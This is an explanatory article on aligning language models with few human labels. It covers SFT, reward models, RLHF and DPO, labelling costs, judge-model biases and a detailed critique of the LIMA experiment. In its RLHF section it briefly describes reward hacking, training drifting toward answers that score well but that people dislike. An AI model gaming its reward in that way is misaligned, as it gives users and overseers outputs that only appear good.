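# Aligning language models with few human labels: methods, evidence and limits

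## Labels, costs and how efficiency is measured

Label-efficient alignment is the study of how to turn a pretrained language model into a useful and safe assistant with few human judgments. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both continuations occur in its training text. Developers change this behaviour by training the model further on answers that people have written or compared. Collecting these human-written answers and judgments, called labels, is slow and expensive. The largest projects use hundreds of thousands of labels or more. A university group or a small company may have a label budget (the number of labels it can afford) of a few hundred or a few thousand.

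Researchers have proposed many ways to align language models with few human labels, from hand-picking training examples to having language models label data instead of people. Their claims are hard to compare because papers define savings differently and often use another language model to evaluate the results.

### From a pretrained model to an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a sequence of training steps that most developers have followed since OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022. The survey illustrates the steps with a user's question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. The question comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

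Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It uses demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer that the model should imitate. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss on one demonstration, which training reduces, is

−log π(y | x)

and it falls toward zero as the model becomes certain to give that answer. For the South African question, a labeller would write out a good reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa, and the model would learn to reproduce it token by token.

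Writing good answers takes time, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In the PRISM example, the model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's reply. The label shows only which answer is better relative to the other. Lambert points out in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from the choice when both answers are wrong.

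A reward model turns these choices into scores. Developers usually make one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with a single numerical output, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

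P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. If the model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 3 and the Zuma answer at 1, it predicts that 88% of judgments would favour Ramaphosa. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

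In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model as SFT left it, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from π₀'s. The number τ sets the size of the penalty for this movement, which is needed because the reward model is only an estimate from a limited set of labels. Without the penalty, training can drift toward answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure called reward hacking. On the South African question, the model would sample several replies and shift probability toward those that the reward model scores similarly to the Ramaphosa one.

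Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x)

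The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody could compute in practice, cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the language model itself supplies. With β in place of τ, A for the preferred answer and B for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) ] )

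At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1.

Developers can use one purchased set of comparisons for both SFT and DPO. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used the preferred answer from each comparison as a demonstration for SFT, then used the whole comparison for DPO. Some tasks need no preference labels because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and developers now train directly on such checks. Human judgments remain necessary for helpfulness, tone and much of safety, where no program can determine which answer is better.

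### What a label costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, gives the most detailed recent account of ordinary labelling costs. It estimates that one human-labelled comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. These prices are low partly because several co-authors labelled without pay, and partly because language models had already checked many of the factual answers. If a five-minute comparison cost the full $0.70, the rate was $8.40 an hour.

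A project with $2,000 could buy about 2,900 comparisons at $0.70 each, or 20,000 at $0.10. At the Skywork team's pace, labeling the smaller set would take a week or slightly more and the larger set seven to ten weeks, so time may limit a small project before money does.

Other estimates for non-specialist work are higher. Banerjee and colleagues took the total paid to workers on a 2022 crowdsourcing project, at least $60,000, and divided it by the number of samples to get $1.30 to $1.55 each. They offer this as a plausible price for commissioning similar data today, counting only labour. Labelling simple categories is much cheaper than labelling comparisons. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers paid £9 an hour labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each.

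Expert labels belong to a different market. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI systems, advertised an average of $86 an hour (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the medians for individual platforms ranged from $24 to $300. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

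The price of a label depends on the annotator's hourly rate and how long each judgment takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. At $86 an hour, that comes to $10 a comparison. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 3,069 judgments of legal work and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or $16 a judgment, although many of the lawyers worked for free. Half of the judgments were scores against a detailed checklist, which took more than twice as long as comparisons, so a comparison probably came to $10 or less.

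Prices for medical labels vary so widely that an average would mislead. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for a comparison that took about half an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, paid US physicians $200 an hour. At that rate, the same half-hour would cost $100.

| Judgment | Price of one | What $2,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
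| Hate-speech category for a short comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.08 | 24,000 |
| Comparison by trained annotators (Liu, Zeng and colleagues) | $0.10–$0.70 | 2,900–20,000 |
| Comparison by crowd workers (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | 1,500 |
| Medical comparison (*ProMedical*) | $4 | 500 |
| Comparison of long answers at $86 an hour | $10 | 200 |
| Judgment of legal work (Yang and colleagues) | $16 | 125 |
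| Comparison written and labelled by models (Banerjee and colleagues) | $0.01–$0.02 | 100,000–200,000 |

Commercial buyers also face a minimum contract size. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor settle what the instructions mean. Vendors also give priority to large customers. A team with $2,000 will usually have to recruit its own annotators or do the labelling itself.

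Well-known datasets are far larger than such a team could commission. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations, and Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At $0.70 each, that many comparisons would cost about $1 million. The worked budget covers 2,900, or 0.2% as many. Liu, Zeng and colleagues discuss preference datasets of 80,000, 700,000 and 2.4 million pairs, and their own has 40 million.

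These totals include many examples that people did not write or fully check. More than 99% of the 40 million Skywork pairs contain text written by language models, and people fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the pairs. In Alpaca, a popular Stanford set of 52,000 demonstrations, an OpenAI model wrote the answers. Comparing a small project's 2,900 human comparisons with a dataset of millions therefore often means comparing human labels with machine output.

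### The label-efficiency ratio

A claim of efficiency needs a common measure. The label-efficiency ratio is the number of labels that a baseline method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number that the new method needs to reach the same level:

ratio = labels needed by the baseline / labels needed by the new method

If a model needs 6,000 randomly chosen comparisons to reach a target but only 2,000 chosen by a new rule, the ratio is 3. A claimed tenfold saving means a ratio of 10.

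The result depends heavily on the target, so a ratio reported for one target may not hold for another. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on growing numbers of human comparisons of summaries, and recorded how often a judge preferred its summaries to reference ones. The judge preferred the model's summaries 41% of the time before this training. That share fell to 20% with 230 comparisons, climbed back to 42% with 6,000, and reached 52% with 10,000 and 53% with 12,000. This baseline therefore needs no labels to reach 41% but thousands to reach 42%, and going from 52% to 53% takes another 2,000.

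Flat curves also produce large ratios from small improvements. Suppose each doubling of the labels adds 1 percentage point to performance. If a method is 3 points better than its baseline with the same labels, the baseline needs three doublings to catch up, which gives a ratio of 8. If each doubling adds 3 points, the same advantage gives a ratio of 2. The ratio can therefore be largest where extra labels have almost stopped helping.

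The choice of baseline matters as much. The fairest one for most methods in this field is the random baseline, which uses the same number of examples or comparisons, drawn at random from the same pool. If 1,000 selected examples do as well as all 52,000, the selection rule may be the reason, or the pool may be so repetitive that any 1,000 would have done as well. Only a comparison with a random draw can show which explanation is right.

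Finally, papers differ in what they count as a label. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators could also mark the passages they liked and disliked. This raised the time per item only from 419 to 455 seconds, and it let the researchers build an average of 10.4 training pairs from each item, compared with one from a plain comparison. They describe the method as more than nine times faster per pair. That figure fairly describes output per hour but doesn't measure label efficiency, because a model may not learn as much from ten pairs derived from one reading as from ten separate judgments.

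Counts of human labels tend to leave out those used for testing. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one classifier was trained on only 530 human labels, which cost $44. The test set used to measure its accuracy had 1,200 labels, which would cost about $100 at the same price per label.

### Three savings under one name

Papers use "data-efficient" to mean at least three things: needing fewer human labels, fewer training examples or less computation. A method can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

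Picking 1,000 demonstrations out of Alpaca's 52,000 shortens training, by a factor of 52 if the number of passes over the data stays the same. It saves no annotation, because all 52,000 examples already had answers before the selection. A team that starts with no answers benefits from the result only if it can tell in advance which 1,000 prompts to have answered. The selection may use up some of the computation saved, for instance when a large model has to grade all 52,000 examples.

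In the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early version of their training set, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But selecting those pairs relied on months of human labelling, so using fewer training examples did not reduce the cost of the labelling. The team also cut its training computation by about 35% just by processing more examples at each step, without changing the number of examples or labels.

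Using fewer human labels can raise other costs. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced human labellers with a model, they had it judge each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. This eliminated the cost of human labelling but increased the cost of computing, a worthwhile trade at one or two cents a pair. For a project that spends most of its money on people, a label-efficiency ratio is informative only if both its numerator and denominator count human labels.

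### Judge models, simulated annotators and win rates

Most of the evidence on small budgets comes from experiments that use judge models, which are language models or reward models that label or grade answers in place of a person. A judge model that supplies the training labels in an experiment about human labelling acts as a simulated annotator. Researchers use simulated annotators because comparing, for example, ten selection rules at five budget sizes would otherwise require paying people for many sets of labels.

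Judge models also produce the usual measure of success, the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Banerjee and colleagues computed theirs on 2,048 prompts held out of training, using a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to judge answers against existing reference answers. With that many prompts, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 2 points in either direction. Win rates depend on the judge and on the answers being compared against, so figures from two papers are rarely comparable.

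Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and the other 66%. The judge was roughly as close to each person as the two people were to each other, although with 50 comparisons any of these percentages could be off by about 12 points. The two people's low agreement on summaries also leaves little certainty about which summary was better.

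Simulated annotators are probably more consistent than real ones. The model that supplied the training labels in the same study agreed with its own majority verdict in 92% of repeated votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. Repeated votes by one model are not equivalent to votes by two people, but the difference suggests that an experiment with a single simulated annotator contains less disagreement than a real project would. A method that needs 1,000 simulated labels may therefore need more from people. A simulated annotator can also make the same mistake every time, so its consistency does not show that its labels are accurate.

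The best-known of these mistakes is a preference for long answers. Yang and colleagues list length and the order of the answers among the irrelevant features that sway language models when they grade. Researchers can deal with order by shuffling the answers, but length is harder to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. Human labels have the same bias, and Lambert counts wordiness among the habits that models learn from preference data.

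Surface features can outweigh content in a reward model's scores. RM-Bench tests for this by pairing a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varying the style of both. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that one of their company's earlier reward models, with 27 billion parameters, scored the correct answer higher 72% of the time when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, it did so only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Their newer 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 95% to 87%, so better training data can remove much of the bias.

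A judge's bias toward long answers is especially damaging to claims about training with few labels. If a selection rule happens to favour long demonstrations, the model trained on them will write longer answers, the judge will prefer those answers, and the rule will appear to save labels even if people find the answers no better. The risk grows when the same judge labels the training data and grades the result, because the model is then trained to match that judge's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues used models from two different developers for the two jobs, which reduces this problem but does not help if both models favour long answers. Some benchmarks report a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long. If a paper gives only the raw win rate, it helps to check the average length of the answers.

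## The LIMA experiment: fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

The best-known evidence that a small label budget can be enough comes from *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a May 2023 paper by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta AI. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, also called LIMA, on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. On balance, crowd workers preferred its answers to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The team offered the result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a style.

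Zhou and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and it became a standard reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches "the LIMA principle", that 1,000 carefully curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. Large developers have not followed this principle. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), modern systems are often trained on millions of demonstrations, some written by people and some by models.

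### The 1,000 examples

The team wanted prompts that were as varied as possible and answers that all had the style of a helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit (r/WritingPrompts) | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
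| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer forums. The researchers dropped five niche forums, divided the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects such as cooking and travel, and sampled so that the largest forums would not dominate. From each forum, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. Automatic filters removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers also removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists.

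For each example from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, the researchers picked one of 19 categories and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the article as the answer, changing "This article" at the start to "The following answer". Reddit required more manual work because its most popular replies are often jokes. The researchers chose 150 pieces from a Reddit forum where users write stories and poems from a given premise.

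They wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves, including 13 refusals of harmful requests. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that had improved the model in early trials. The last 50 examples each came from a different task in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing. The team lightly edited some of these examples to match the style of their own answers.

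The full set contains about 750,000 tokens. Judging by the average lengths, the 200 wikiHow articles make up almost half of it.

### Training and the choice of checkpoint

The base model was the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had released earlier in 2023. The researchers trained it for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples, which comes to about 470 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001 over the run. To limit memorization, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

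Developers usually decide when to stop training by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Rising perplexity normally means the model has begun to memorize its training examples. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did ChatGPT's grades for its answers. The researchers had no reliable automatic signal, so they chose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between the 5th and 10th epochs by reading the checkpoints' answers to 50 development prompts.

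These prompts also influenced the training data. When the model failed on requests that specified how to structure the answer, the team added six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with fixed headings. The model then did much better on new requests of this kind, including one for a marketing plan, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

### The human evaluation

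The test set had 300 prompts. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 were question titles from Reddit. The first group had written the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had significant contact beforehand and that their shared assumptions are visible in the data.

The team sampled one answer per prompt from LIMA and from each of five other models: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, DaVinci003, and a version of Alpaca made by training the same 65B LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and said which was significantly better, or that neither was. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two called a tie. By the same measure, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time.

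In the headline results, LIMA's answer was "equivalent or strictly preferred" on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. *MetaAI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the wins from the ties. The last column below adds the score LIMA would have had if it and its rival were equally good, with the same number of ties.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA equal or preferred | Score if evenly matched |
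|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 62.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 61% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 62.5% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 60.5% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 60.5% |

"Equal or preferred in 43% of cases" therefore means that LIMA lost to GPT-4 in 57% of cases and won in only 18%. By the same measure, GPT-4 was equal or preferred to LIMA in 82%. LIMA's 58% against Bard is more than half but below the 62.5% that an equally good model would score. LIMA clearly beat Alpaca and clearly lost to GPT-4 and Claude. The results against Bard and DaVinci003 are less certain because, with 300 prompts, chance alone would produce gaps that large 7% to 8% of the time.

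The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

### Diversity, quality, quantity and dialogue

The team ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time, to learn which features of the data mattered. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the helpfulness of five answers to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

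To test the effect of diversity, LIMA compared training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. LIMA acknowledges that the two sites may differ in other ways. For example, the wikiHow answers in its training set are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones.

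To test the effect of data quality, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared models fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. Filtering raised the average grade of the models' responses by 0.5 points. Some of that gain may reflect length and layout, because the filters remove short answers as well as bad ones, and the grading instructions reserve a 6 for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

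LIMA tested the effect of quantity by training on larger and larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. The grades stayed flat even with 16 times as many examples.

A separate experiment tested LIMA in multi-turn conversation, which the 1,000 single-turn examples did not cover. In 6 of 10 live conversations, LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 based on Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. This is a large gain for 30 examples, although the test sample was small.

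### From LIMA to "a small set suffices"

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a strong pretrained model needs only limited instruction data to produce high-quality answers. A small project might take this to mean that 1,000 good demonstrations are enough and that spending money on more would be a waste. That advice depends on six premises:

1. Other base models respond to 1,000 examples as the 65B LLaMA did.
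2. The test prompts represent what users will ask for.
3. The graders responded to the quality of the answers and not only to their style.
4. The rival models show what a larger label budget buys.
5. More examples of any kind would have added as little as more Stack Exchange answers did.
6. A small project can afford 1,000 comparable examples.

### Base models and prompts

Even in the original study, the 7B model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Ratings rose with the size of the base model, while more conversations made little difference. This fits LIMA's claim that models learn their abilities almost entirely in pretraining, but it also means that a team with a weak base model should not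 expect LIMA's results.

Base models also differ in how much instruction data they have already seen. *BLEUBERI* (2025) judged that Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker than Qwen2.5 because it had probably seen little or no such data in pretraining. The researchers trained Llama on 50,000 demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but did not report whether 1,000 would have been enough. When a base model's pretraining text includes many instructions with answers, the demonstrations added later are only part of the instruction data behind the result.

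The test prompts were mostly open-ended requests for advice, explanations or writing. Of 50 that the LIMA team examined, 43 had a related example in the training set. LIMA did about as well on 20 prompts with no related example, where 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed. But the kind of training example matters more for tasks with a right answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of the test task. The models trained on the test task did far better at school mathematics and at questions that require combining several facts.

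Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, repeated the LIMA training on MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open models from MosaicML. Across 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, LIMA's examples improved both models, but less than MosaicML's own datasets did. Those datasets contain many short question-answering tasks like the ones in the benchmarks. The 30B model did as well with a random 1,000 examples from its MosaicML dataset as with all 56,200, and the 7B model did as well with a random 5,000 as with all 59,300. A small set was therefore enough if it contained the right kinds of task, even though nobody selected the examples by hand.

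### Graders and baselines

The benchmark ranking reversed when GPT-4 judged the models' answers. Jha and colleagues found that, on LIMA's test prompts, GPT-4 chose the 30B model trained on LIMA over the one trained on all 56,200 examples 60.7% of the time, and over the one trained on the random 1,000 79.5% of the time. The LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and the researchers concede that GPT-4's judgments may simply be biased toward that style.

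People can also mistake style for accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers rated about 70% of their imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet training on ChatGPT conversations did not improve the model's accuracy on factual questions about Wikipedia topics. In one example, the model explained a machine learning technique in the same confident, orderly format as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong. LIMA's evaluation could have missed such errors despite the agreement between GPT-4 and its crowd workers, since both may reward the same style.

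The *MetaAI* essay criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks. Some readers replied that human evaluation is usually more informative, because benchmark questions leak into training data, and that alignment training rarely changes scores on knowledge tests. These are fair points about benchmarks, but the crowd workers still may not have checked the facts in LIMA's answers. The evaluation also used only one answer per prompt, which gives little evidence of reliability. Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often leads to a weak answer.

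Four of the five models compared with LIMA had different base models, so those comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the training data. The team did not test the obvious alternative, the same 65B LLaMA after RLHF. Alpaca shared LIMA's base model, but its demonstrations came from an OpenAI model and were much shorter. LIMA's win over Alpaca shows that training on 1,000 examples of one kind can give better results than training on 52,000 of another, but not that careful curation was the reason, because no baseline used randomly chosen examples.

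Later studies compared LIMA's examples with the same number of examples from other datasets. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained ten base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. LIMA's examples brought no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, another general-purpose dataset. But only 2 of the 12 benchmarks measured how well the models followed instructions, so the result is stronger evidence about knowledge and problem-solving than about conversation quality.

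Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested open-ended answers in *Long Is More for Alignment*. Instead of curating examples by hand, they trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With Llama-2-7B as the base model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so length alone does not explain the gap. The Alpaca set beat LIMA's on two of the three base models tested, the exception being Llama-2-13B. Hand curation can produce a good training set, but selecting examples automatically by length produced one that was about as good or better.

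*LIMI* (2025) extends the "less is more" claim to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. A model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on a benchmark of such tasks, against 47.8% for one trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset. As in the comparison with Alpaca, the two datasets differ in content as well as size, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to size alone.

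### More data, from more places

The flat curve in LIMA's quantity test comes from one small model, one grader and one source. Zhou and colleagues suggest that quantity helps only when the prompts also become more varied, and adding more Stack Exchange answers added little variety. A project with money for another 2,000 demonstrations would probably spend it on the kinds of request its first 1,000 missed.

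Jha and colleagues came close to testing this by mixing LIMA's examples with random ones from MosaicML's datasets. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained with 5,000 extra examples to its LIMA-only version 65.1% of the time, even though the test prompts were LIMA's own. It preferred the 30B model trained with 1,000 extra examples to its LIMA-only version only 46.7% of the time, but the mixed-data model's benchmark scores rose almost to those of the 30B model trained on all 56,200 examples. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference between the two sizes may be due to chance.

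Later studies have mostly found the same plateau for general assistants. Harada and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples on three base models. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023) found that general conversational ability appears at around 1,000 examples and then improves slowly, whereas mathematical reasoning needs much more data.

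On harder tasks, performance levels off later or not at all. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software problems that a coding agent could resolve rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as its training set grew to 60,000 examples, and the gains slowed only after 48,000. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports results from training on random samples of increasing size from one pool of machine-generated examples. The score rose from 13.7 for the base model to 16.0 with 100 examples, 20.2 with 1,000, and 22.8 with the full 9,625. There was no sign of a plateau, but the first 1,000 examples produced 6.5 of the 9.1 points gained.

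A good score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also be a poor guide to how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. LIMA made 15 passes over a small dataset, a common approach that *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examined on mathematical problems. Repeating fewer examples more often gave higher SFT scores but smaller gains from later reinforcement learning than training once on more varied data. A project that plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore need more demonstrations than it takes to get a good SFT score.

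### The cost of curation

Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the mental effort of constructing the examples, which is hard to scale up. They do not quantify this effort. The 200 answers they wrote average 334 tokens each, or about 50,000 words in total. If each answer took half an hour, the writing alone would have taken 100 hours.

Prolific's *Post training an LLM with human data*, a guide from a company that recruits online research participants, describes a study that paid ordinary writers £5 for ten demonstrations. At an estimated two minutes each, that is about £15 an hour. The demonstrations were short rewrites in the style of a pirate, so 50p is close to a minimum price for one. If LIMA's 200 answers took half an hour each, they would cost £1,500 at that hourly rate, or $8,600 at the $86 an hour that Mercor advertised for specialists. Commissioning all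 1,000 examples on the same basis would cost £7,500 or $43,000, far more than the $2,000 budget considered earlier.

LIMA avoided most of this expense because internet users had already written 750 of its answers for free. Other users had done much of the quality control by voting. Each of the 400 Stack Exchange answers had a score of at least 10, so together they had received at least 4,000 upvotes, which the count of 1,000 examples doesn't include. A team working in a specialist field, or in a language without large, well-moderated forums, would have to pay for both the writing and the checking.

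Hiring people to write examples adds the work of recruiting and screening them. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), researchers recruited online workers to answer 1,000 of Alpaca's prompts. Each worker answered 15 prompts and three screening questions, one of which asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". At that rate, the project needed at least 67 workers, and a sixth of their answers were only for detecting careless work.

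The count of 1,000 also excludes the labels used for testing. Comparing LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts took at least 1,500 human judgments. At $1.30 each, Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for crowd work, 1,500 judgments would cost $1,950.

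## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly everything it needs during pretraining. If so, a project with few labels should have little left to teach. Zhou and colleagues offered LIMA as evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have since tested it in several ways, and the results support some parts of it much better than others.

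### Three claims

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. A model gets its knowledge from pretraining.
2. Post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) mainly teaches style and adds no new abilities.
3. A small number of examples is enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task.

The case for small label budgets depends on the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. Suppose a company has 200 rules about how its assistant should handle refunds, complaints and medical questions. The pretrained model could follow any of these rules without new knowledge or ability, but nothing in its pretraining specifies which rules the company chose. If each demonstration illustrates one rule at random, the company needs about 1,180 demonstrations on average before every rule has appeared once. With 1,000 rules, it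 needs about 7,500. The number of examples a model needs depends on how many choices they must convey and how reliably the model must make them, as well as on what it learned in pretraining.

Success with few examples doesn't prove the first claim either, since a single example can teach a new fact. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that extends what a model can do. SFT can do both, because very good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

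### What post-training changes

Early evidence for the second claim came from comparing models token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model (the same model before alignment) the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

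Most of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. In one answer, the base and aligned models ranked the same token first for the key word "Chihuahua" and for details such as the breed's weight. The two models differed most often at the start of an answer.

The method shows that a base model can continue an answer the aligned model has begun, which is easier than starting one. A few tokens can also change what an answer means. If 7.8% of tokens differ, a 200-token answer contains about 16 that do, and a single "cannot" near the start may be the difference between a refusal and dangerous instructions.

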